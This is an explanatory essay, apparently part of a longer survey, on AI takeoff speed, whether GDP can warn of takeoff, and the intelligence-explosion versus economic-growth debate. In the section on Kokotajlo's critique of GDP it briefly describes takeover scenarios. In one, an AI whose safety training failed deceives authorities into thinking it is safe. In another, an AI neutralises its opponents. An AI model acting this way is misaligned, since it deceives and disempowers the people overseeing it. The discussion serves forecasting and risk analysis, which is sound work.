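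Chimpanzees are a problem for this view, because their brains are much like ours but they have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for the ability to build nuclear plants either, yet a fairly small change to an ape's brain eventually produced it. The example shows that sudden jumps in impact are possible, but it is weaker evidence of how likely they are when thousands of engineers are searching for each improvement and selling it.

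Yudkowsky also denied that having 95 per cent of a technology brings even 10 per cent of its effect. He knew of no currency that came a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He compared self-improvement to the reaction in a nuclear pile, which dies out just below its threshold and grows just above it. Christiano thought the comparison was wrong. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it could improve AI about as fast as they do, so if people take a year to double AI's capability, the AI that replaces them will at first take about a year too. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

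### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch even if takeoff is gradual. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before or after output accelerates.

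Kokotajlo's central argument is that faster economic growth and a point of no return caused by AI may not arrive together. Both are effects of AI capabilities, but they may need different capabilities, and each capability may take a different time to have its effect. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the Earth's temperature.

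He gives several ways in which the point of no return could come before the economy accelerates. Accelerating the economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. A political or military takeover can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still be worth the money as the secret adviser of a political faction. An AI whose safety training had failed might not need to seize anything. It would only have to help persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid.

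Some of the most important uses of AI would hardly appear in GDP. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret instead of selling access to them. Persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe. An AI might build what it needed without paying anyone. Kokotajlo accepted this last possibility when a reader raised it.

Kokotajlo also argues that if AI acquires all the strategically important skills at about the same time, a sudden takeoff becomes more likely and economic output will give little warning. If it acquires them separately, the skills that raise output may come before or after the dangerous ones. The second half is weaker than the first, because skills that arrive separately could still tend to arrive in a particular order. Christiano's investment argument is a reason to expect the profitable skills early.

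### A precedent from before 1700

Christiano once described slow takeoff as being like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo used the same comparison to argue against him. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear whose empires would shape the world. But world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and didn't speed up much until about 1850.

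A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700. Compressing this history into a modern timescale, the commenter wouldn't be surprised if American output doubled in 15 years, then again in seven, and a cautious observer agreed only at the end of the second doubling that a new era of growth had begun.

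Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. The exchange depends on very uncertain estimates of output and population, but it shows that growth can accelerate for a long time before people can distinguish it from a recovery or noise. AI Impacts looked for precedents for a sudden takeoff, in which world output doubles without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. One candidate is between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when nobody kept economic records.

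### Ordinary growth until the end

Kokotajlo thinks output might accelerate too late for GDP to be a good measure of takeoff. Yudkowsky mainly expected that output would never accelerate while people were still alive to measure it. Growth would stay at about 5 per cent a year, and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". His scenario would meet Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff only if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as doubling world output.

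His first reason was that the AI that ends the world would be the first to cross some threshold, such as being able to improve itself without limit. His second was regulation. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but needed years to get permission to sell it. Better AI would lead to more houses only where the law allowed construction. He argued that an economy like this rewards intelligence only when it is great enough to get around the rules.

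Christiano answered with a list of things that AI could improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might forbid them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. He conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

If regulation keeps GDP on trend, it will do so whether AI's abilities are rising smoothly or about to jump. Yudkowsky's argument about regulation therefore supports Kokotajlo's complaint that GDP can't reveal a sudden jump in capability, but it gives no reason to expect one.

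Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by at least 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve and wanted to exclude rebounds from a pandemic, but said that growth of 10 per cent clearly caused by AI would look like the start of the scenario Christiano predicted. They never settled the terms, partly because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

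Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, was an earlier test. Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if it had stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two years. Christiano objected that someone who allows for every outcome can't later claim that events proved him right. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, though a view can be true without predicting much. At the software company that He et al. studied, spending on a rival coding tool rose about twentyfold per developer in nine months, which is much more abrupt than one doubling a year, but the company was only one customer.

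### Would a better measure of output help?

GDP leaves out much of what people gain from AI. Yudkowsky worried that competition would keep the income from a product like Codex far below the value it produced. Adding consumer surplus to GDP, such as Stanford HAI's estimate of what free chatbots are worth to Americans, would include that missing value, and Christiano's four-year doubling might then appear sooner.

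Even then, output would not follow technology closely. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the original mix of goods costs 55 per cent of what it did, so the old budget buys 1.8 times as much of it. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the mix costs just over 50 per cent, and the budget buys about twice as much. Output measured this way is only slightly higher in the second case, despite a thousandfold difference in the technology. An economist would call this correct, since few people want a thousand times as many translated letters, but it is a serious omission for someone who wants to know what the technology could do in a war.

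AI companies' revenue responds sooner than GDP, and Christiano has since argued that it already counts against a sudden takeoff. He expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose that, on the opposing view, their peak annual revenue before takeoff is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion. Four of those ranges lie below $100 billion, so that view gives revenue a one in three chance of reaching $100 billion before takeoff. Christiano's view implies that revenue will reach that level, so if it did, the evidence would favour his view by three to one.

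The obvious reply is that nobody on the other side proposed those odds. Someone can believe that a new kind of AI will take off suddenly without having an opinion about how much chatbots will earn first, just as conservation of energy doesn't determine how fast a radioactive element decays. People could also have foreseen that AI would earn billions from translation alone. Christiano answered that a claim of sudden takeoff must set some limit on what earlier systems earn, because if they have already transformed the world, the takeoff wasn't sudden. This seems right, but it means revenue becomes strong evidence only when it reaches trillions of dollars.

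Investment rises earlier still, because investors pay for chips before the chips earn anything. Christiano expected AI research spending to reach trillions of dollars a year, with revenue probably in the trillions too, and Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of that money isn't for AI, and spending on buildings and chips isn't the same as spending on research. But another year of growth at the same rate would take the total well past $1 trillion.

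Share prices are another early sign. Kokotajlo considers the value of AI companies a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. Yudkowsky noted that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in price without much effect on the production of steel or houses. Neither revenue nor share prices would reveal a system that a government had built in secret.

### Other markers of takeoff

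Tom Davidson, who set the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth, has also measured takeoff as the time between AI that can automate 20 per cent of jobs and AI that can automate all of them. Astral Codex Ten explains that "can" means the AI is clever enough in principle, so slow adoption doesn't affect the result. But official statistics don't measure what AI could automate, so they can't be used to date these points or AI Impacts' full automation of labour.

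Ajeya Cotra, in the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by the pace of progress in physical technology. She takes the average rate of improvement over roughly the past 20 years in technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of such progress the world will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. On a typical fast view, physical technology changes little while AI improves itself for some months, and then centuries of progress happen within months or even days. On a slow view, AI also has to automate the factories that make its chips, so the acceleration is more gradual and people see it coming. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, because they think AI would speed up research only modestly or just stop it from slowing down.

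Cotra's measure includes weapons, which matter to governments whether or not anyone sells them. It also shows why people who agree on when AGI will arrive can disagree completely about policy. A six-month lead in AI might give a country centuries of advances in military technology if takeoff is fast, but very little if the sceptics are right. The measure is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for a year of progress in batteries or spacecraft.

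The AI Futures Project measures takeoff by progress in AI research rather than by GDP. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) uses milestones such as an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineers, one that can do all the work of its best researchers, and finally superintelligence. A shorter time between milestones means a faster takeoff. The project also estimates how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help. These measures could give the earliest warning of takeoff, but outsiders depend on companies to report them.

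Kokotajlo's earlier proposal has no single number. He would call a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

1. Smaller failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one.
2. The leading AI systems differ from one another, so they don't all share the same faults.
3. Many more people are worried about the risks.
4. Several projects, not just one or two, are near the front.
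5. The world is already changing fast and in strange ways.

He describes two scenarios in which these conditions and GDP indicate different takeoff speeds. In one, profitable AI has alarmed everyone for years, but companies deploy it so slowly that growth leaps from 3 to 300 per cent only after humans lose control. This is a slow takeoff by his conditions and a fast one by Christiano's. In the other, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

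The five conditions describe what safety researchers want to know, but two observers could easily disagree about whether the world had become strange enough. Choosing a marker afterwards is also suspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Yudkowsky complains that progress often looks gradual in retrospect because by then people know which quantity to plot.

### What would count against each side?

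| Observation | Whose view it would damage |
|---|---|
| World output grows by 10 per cent in a year, clearly because of AI, with no catastrophe | Yudkowsky's |
| AI earns trillions of dollars a year and companies spend trillions on AI research | Yudkowsky's |
| AI does most AI research for several years, and progress speeds up step by step | Yudkowsky's |
| A little-known project spends $1 billion and leaps far ahead of the whole industry | Christiano's |
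| A product goes from nothing to $100 billion a year almost at once | Christiano's |
| AI far surpasses human scientists while world output still grows by 3 per cent a year | Christiano's |
| Output accelerates first, and the dangerous abilities reliably follow years later | Kokotajlo's |

The outcomes in these rows wouldn't be equally damaging. Yudkowsky said that his model doesn't rule out 10 per cent growth, so such growth would weaken his view without refuting it. Kokotajlo claims only that output and the point of no return are loosely connected, and a single case could hardly disprove that.

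Christiano takes the most risk, and his definition limits how soon a slow takeoff can end. Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent in 2026 and the first one-year doubling begins at the start of 2030. For output to have doubled over the previous four years, it would have to grow by an average of 25 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. Anyone who expects explosive growth by 2030 must therefore either expect an unprecedented economic boom to begin almost immediately or give up the prediction of a slow takeoff.

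## What do the economic and intelligence-explosion accounts disagree about?

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo disagree about whether economic growth will give warning of a takeoff. Much of that disagreement comes from an older one about what limits technological progress. If the main limit is a shortage of intelligence, machines that think better than people could set off an intelligence explosion. But if factories, energy, instruments and institutions limit progress just as much, smarter machines would remove only one obstacle.

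### Two senses of intelligence, two models of progress

Vinding traces the dispute to two meanings of "intelligence". One is individual cognitive abilities of the kind that IQ tests sample, and the other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. Both sides agree that thinking well helps people reach their goals, but they disagree about how much of the ability to reach goals consists of thinking well, the question that Project Apollo left open.

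Vinding built two deliberately simple models from opposite answers. In the cognition model (his Model 1), human thinking is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological progress. Once AI surpasses people at enough kinds of thinking, perhaps within months or weeks, that bottleneck disappears. AI systems then improve themselves, and the economy doubles every few months or faster.

In the toolbox model (his Model 2), human thinking is an important bottleneck, but so are materials, manufacturing, scientific instruments and energy. Machines overtake people at one skill after another over many decades or even centuries, and growth continues roughly as it has in recent decades.

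Self-improvement is not new in the toolbox model, because in 1500 people were already using their most advanced tools to make better ones. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* takes a modern example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers, so each faster chip helps it design the next. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that Intel's growth was slowing.

The Intel example shows that a feedback loop need not explode, but it is a weak test of the cognition model because Intel's engineers still thought at human speed. If they were the bottleneck, faster computers could help only to a limited extent, and the cognition model would also predict slow growth. A company that had automated its engineers and still grew slowly would be much better evidence against the model.

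Vinding expects that such a company would grow slowly. He argues that hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, even with a million times as many agents writing better software. On this account, whether intelligence can explode is the same question as whether the economy can.

He also points out that human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, while culture and tools have changed. Some groups then may even have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. This is good evidence that brains alone don't produce growth. But the number of people also rose enormously, so the total amount of thinking grew along with culture and tools, and it is hard to separate their effects using historical evidence.

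Vinding places Good, Solomonoff, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge near the cognition model. He places Naam, Chollet and the economist Bryan Caplan, among others, near the toolbox model. Caplan writes in *My Superintelligence Skepticism* that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, and is surprised that Hanson finds superintelligence plausible at all.

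Hanson and Eric Drexler, who is best known for his work on nanotechnology, fit neither model. Both doubt that a single AI will improve itself until it outgrows everyone else, which puts them close to the toolbox model. But both also think AI is quite likely to cause explosive growth, which would come from many AI systems and industries developing together.

"Explosive" covers a huge range of growth rates. An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year, Davidson's threshold, doubles in about two years and eight months. One that doubles every two months grows by 6,300 per cent a year. So someone could find Davidson's scenario plausible and still reject the cognition model.

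Computers overtook people at arithmetic long ago without causing an intelligence explosion. A defender of the cognition model can reply that an explosion may depend on other skills, such as strategic planning or programming. Vinding takes this reply seriously but doubts that any set of mental skills would improve hardware much, because many machines are near their physical limits. Electric motors, pumps and power lines are often about 90 per cent efficient, so no amount of thought will double their efficiency.

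In response to arguments of this kind, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but claims that another always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. An economy could also grow by building more motors instead of better ones, if robots made them cheaply.

Kurzweil's pattern doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) mention the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly about the history of technology, and much less about AI itself. This fits the disagreement between Vinding's two models well, though some parts of that disagreement are easier to test.

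Vinding's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2023 he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that American or world GDP would more than double by 2027, and nothing like that has happened. He also saw signs that growth in AI was already past its peak, but the best scores on Epoch AI's index have kept rising at a fairly steady pace. The toolbox model predicts this combination of fast progress in AI and ordinary growth in output, and so does the cognition model until AI can do enough of the thinking.

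### The "betterness explosion"

In 2011 Hanson made fun of the idea of an intelligence explosion. He imagined that people struggle to improve their health, businesses and cities only because nobody has found the right theory of "betterness". Whoever found it could become better at everything, including improving the theory, and would soon rule the world.

A general theory of betterness sounds silly because we have no reason to believe that good health, good jokes and good armies share some quality that a person could increase. Hanson thought the same was true of intelligence. If being intelligent just means being better at achieving things with one's mind, a general theory of intelligence is much like a general theory of betterness. He wrote that such theories might exist but were unlikely to add great power. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore needs evidence that there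 is one general quality to improve.

The argument poses the biggest problem for people who define intelligence by results, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do. A high score on such a measure doesn't show that the agent has a single quality that a designer could increase. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion depends on a narrower ability, designing AI better than people do, which could improve quickly even if there were no general quality called intelligence.

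One critic replied that Hanson's comparison was unfair. A better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, but many kinds of thinking might share one, such as learning from examples, and improving it would improve them all. The critic has a point, since Hanson's argument can't rule out such a mechanism. It shows only that having a word for intelligence isn't evidence that one exists.

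*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* argues that if "strength" is a useful concept, "intelligence" should be too. People's scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The pattern also holds beyond people, since GPT-4 does better than GPT-3 on both parts of the test.

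But abilities can rise and fall together without sharing a cause that is easy to improve. Suppose every mental task draws equally on 100 parts of the brain. People with good parts will do well at everything, so scores on different tasks will be closely correlated, yet making one part twice as good will improve each task by only about 1 per cent. Hanson explains the correlation between people's abilities in roughly this way, and Vinding compares intelligence to GDP for the same reason. GPT-4 was also trained with far more computing power than GPT-3, which could have improved all its abilities at once.

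Language models are still some evidence against Hanson's view. Developers trained them mainly to predict the next word, and the models became better at translation, programming and law exams without a separate research programme for each. So one process can improve many abilities together. But that process has taken enormous amounts of text and computing power, unlike a theory that somebody could discover and apply overnight.

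### What separates people from chimpanzees?

The best reply to Hanson is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Humans resemble chimpanzees but are substantially cleverer, and control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison "pretty compelling" before questioning it, and notes that Yudkowsky used it against Chollet. Whatever evolution changed seems to have helped humans with everything from designing cars to trading shares, so in at least one case there was a general ability that could be improved.

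Hanson interprets the same history differently. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage from Hanson's book arguing that human and other primate brains differ only modestly. Hanson says this difference at first let humans innovate faster but didn't make them perform better. He argues that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which plausibly has a threshold.

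Such a threshold could work as follows. Suppose each invention leads to 0.9 further inventions, on average, before people forget it. One invention then leads to a total of ten, counting itself, and progress stops. If each leads to 1.1 others, the number of inventions grows without limit. A slight improvement in memory or speech could take a species from 0.9 to 1.1, and the difference in results would eventually be vast. A threshold would also explain why chimpanzees don't rule the many animals less clever than they are.

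In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) calls the gap between modern humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". People use symbolic language and build on earlier inventions, while chimpanzees barely do either. Since people already have these abilities, an AI can't pull far ahead of them by gaining the same ones.

Vinding is right about that threshold, but there may be others. Unlike a person, an AI might be able to copy a skilled colleague's mind and rewrite its own. In the conversation Vinding was replying to, Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann raise the possibility of a similar threshold for self-improvement. The condition for accelerating AI research is a threshold of this kind. The chimpanzee example makes it more believable that a small change can have huge effects, but it can't show how near AI is to the next threshold.

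### One project or the whole economy?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008, a live debate from 2011 and some later material. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would "go FOOM", meaning that one AI would become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours, and would soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but he thought the gains would spread among many firms and systems.

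Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but his tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

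Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he called recursivity. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, but the programmer still has to think of the next improvement, which a better AI could also do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what makes a race unequal. Hanson listed factors such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and early wins that help the winner win again. Leaked information and shared standards keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several more, so they mainly disagreed about how strong each factor would be.

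The size of a lead also depends on how fast everyone is improving. If a rival is always a fixed time behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). With a six-month lag and capability that doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 64 times as capable, but if leaks cut the lag to one month, the factor falls to 2. Locality therefore depends on whether secrets leak faster than AI improves.

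So far, Hanson's view has done better on this question. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, scores the debate by whose followers later events would have surprised more. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to remain so different that they could hardly use one another's improvements, whereas Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for most technologies. Nearly all leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text.

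Critics in the comments dispute part of that score. Companies still train most large models from scratch instead of reusing what a rival's model has learned. Engineers can combine two models by averaging their internal numbers, but generally only if the models shared their early training. One critic also thought Yudkowsky had meant the improvements an AI makes to its own thinking, not changes to the general design. These objections weaken Hanson's score on exchanging knowledge, but it is hard to deny that designs have converged.

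Secrecy could still make the race more local. The leading companies publish less than they used to, and they use their own AI to build its successors, as UberTool planned. Unlike UberTool, they also sell their products as they go. OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating AI research, and neither is far ahead of the other.

### A few large insights or many small ones?

Yudkowsky guessed in the debate that about ten insights, and possibly only one or two, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. If so, a small team might find them before anyone else noticed. Hanson believed that large insights were rare and that most progress came from small ones, in which case no team could make all the discoveries alone.

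They also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's, given the right program. Hanson thought AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. AlexNet, the image classifier usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, fits Hanson's description. Its builders used known methods in 2012, with graphics chips that let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have.

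According to one commenter's figures, algorithms became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed less than a third of the combined gain. Other commenters thought the two had contributed about equally. By either estimate, computing power accounted for much of the gain, though it may not be possible to fully separate the two contributions, because many algorithmic improvements work well only in large models.

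Yudkowsky's defenders imagine sending either the transformer design or modern chips back to researchers in 2008. They argue that researchers with the design could soon have built useful language models on the hardware they had, while those with only the chips would have needed many years to work out what to do with them. Nobody can run this experiment, but it does show that the chips alone were not sufficient.

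The evidence is mixed on how much AI needs human knowledge. Hanson thought that an AI would need much of the knowledge civilisation has accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought that the right design could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a victory. But DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game more complicated than Go, needed human games to get started. Language models also learn from a large share of everything people have written, though training on problems with checkable answers makes them less dependent on it.

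Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson admired it, but modern AI doesn't use it. Hanson also thought that computer simulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely than AI to come first, but they are still a distant prospect.

Yudkowsky later said he had also predicted that simple designs would generalise widely, as GPT-3 did. The reviewer could not find this prediction clearly stated in the debate. Even so, Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc suggests that he would have been more surprised by GPT-3 than Yudkowsky.

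The reviewer concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but allows for anything from a draw to a clear win. One commenter credits Yudkowsky on two points, short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson on two others, the importance of computing power and of large, well-funded projects that sell to the world. The commenter's summary seems the fairest, because it doesn't depend on how anyone weights a dozen minor predictions. It also leaves the main prediction open, since no AI has yet tried to improve itself without people.

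### Weeks or years?

In his book, Hanson compares a sudden, local intelligence explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius builds a genius AI that invents super-weapons in a hidden laboratory. He lists fifteen arguments against it, including that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. One commenter complained that Hanson often states his claims more strongly than his sources support, and Muehlhauser agreed.

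Yudkowsky's timescale looks less likely for current kinds of AI, because an AI that needed a months-long training run for each improvement could improve only a few times a year. An AI that found a way to improve without retraining could move faster. Anthropic's experience also suggests a timescale longer than weeks, since Claude does a growing share of the research work but this has not yet led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

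But Hanson also expects growth that is fast by ordinary standards. The rate he has projected for an economy of machine minds is closer to a doubling every few months than to Davidson's 30 per cent a year. To an office worker who lost a job to it, an economy that doubled in three months might feel much like a sudden takeoff. The difference between the two accounts matters more to governments, because regulators and rivals would keep some power to respond if many firms were competing, but not if a single AI dominated.

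Around 2006, the engineer J Storrs Hall predicted another route, in which AI would start to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in. He modelled this on aviation, which attracted almost no investment before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. In his account, progress attracts investment, which drives more progress, without needing a machine that redesigns itself. This describes the years since 2016 better than either a breakthrough in a secret laboratory or steady growth along old trends.

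### Research or ordinary work?

In a newer form of the dispute, both sides expect AI to have enormous effects. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues against the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research and development (R&D). It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has expressed similar hopes for research.

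In the article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make two main arguments. The first is that R&D has historically accounted for only about 20 per cent of labour productivity growth, while most of the rest came from things like better-equipped workers.

That share doesn't limit what research could contribute in future. Suppose labour productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and research provides 0.4 points of it. If AI made research contribute ten times as much, growth would rise to 5.6 per cent even if nothing else changed, and research would account for most of it. The historical share is better evidence against modest forecasts, in which AI makes researchers perhaps twice as productive. Growth would then rise only to 2.4 per cent.

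The second argument is about which jobs AI can automate first. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that most of a researcher's job depends on abilities other than reasoning, such as acting independently, working with images and equipment as well as text, and keeping track of a long project. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs. Those jobs are worth far more in total than research, so automating them would create more value.

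This argument is strong for researchers in general but weaker for AI researchers. They work almost entirely on computers, where many results are quick to check, and AI companies have far more data on their own work than on anybody else's. AI might therefore automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, so it matters whether narrow capabilities lead to broader ones.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the article but suggests that research could matter more strategically even if it creates less economic value. A state could gain a decisive advantage by automating weapons research that made up a tiny part of its GDP. This applies Kokotajlo's complaint about GDP to one sector.

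The reply also draws on Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, who expect an intelligence explosion to lead to an industrial one. In their account, AI first automates AI research, which produces a huge supply of cheap cognitive labour. AI then directs workers and designs robots, and the robots build factories that make more robots. If so, the two sides would be answering different questions. Broad automation could create most of the value, as Epoch AI's article claims, but AI research would determine when that automation began and who controlled it.

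The AI Futures Project expects the research loop to determine nearly everything. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself repeatedly in the next two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make existing calculations of what AI can't do irrelevant. The paper was a reply to researchers who regard AI as a normal technology, but it would also apply to Epoch AI. The argument depends on the loop being strong enough, and attempts to measure its strength put AI research either below the threshold or close to it.

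### Fast growth without an intelligence explosion

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to forecast AI at Epoch AI, combine Hanson's fast growth with long timelines. According to the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible and don't expect AGI before 2045. Yet they are convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two, growing 41 to 100 per cent a year. They now run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in broad automation.

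Their position shows that someone can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect fast growth. If machines can do everything workers do, output can buy more workers, and growth becomes explosive even if no machine is cleverer than a person. In the model, factories, robots and power stations have to multiply, which is why they expect doublings in a year or two rather than weeks.

It is also a poor guide to dates. Erdil and Barnett agree that broad automation will matter most, but in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* Erdil expects AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expects 10 to 15. They disagree about how hard it will be to build AI that can act independently for long periods. Barnett's dates are therefore closer to those of many people who expect an intelligence explosion, even though his view of how the world will change is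 closer to Erdil's.

### What would settle each question?

| Question | Intelligence-explosion answer | Economic answer | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is thinking the main limit on progress? | Yes, by far | It is one limit among many (Hanson thinks growth could still explode) | AI does nearly all scientific and engineering thinking, and physical technology either speeds up sharply or keeps its old pace |
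| Is there one general ability to improve? | Yes, as the gap between humans and chimpanzees suggests | Probably not; "intelligence" covers many skills and tools | A single design change, with no extra data or computing power, either improves performance on nearly all kinds of task or helps with only a few |
| Will one project pull ahead of everyone? | Yes, because its gains feed back into its own work | No, because ideas, products and standards spread | The leader's advantage over its nearest rivals grows or shrinks as AI takes over AI research |
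| Does progress need a few insights or many? | A few large ones | Thousands of small ones, plus hardware | A small team with ordinary hardware overtakes the largest companies, or repeated attempts fail |
| How long will the main jump take? | Weeks or less in Yudkowsky's version, months or years in later ones | Years or decades, though growth could become very fast | The time between AI that matches the best researchers and AI that far surpasses them all |
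| What will cause most of AI's impact? | Automated AI research, which then transforms everything else | Automation of ordinary work across the economy | AI replaces AI researchers years before most other office workers, or at about the same time |
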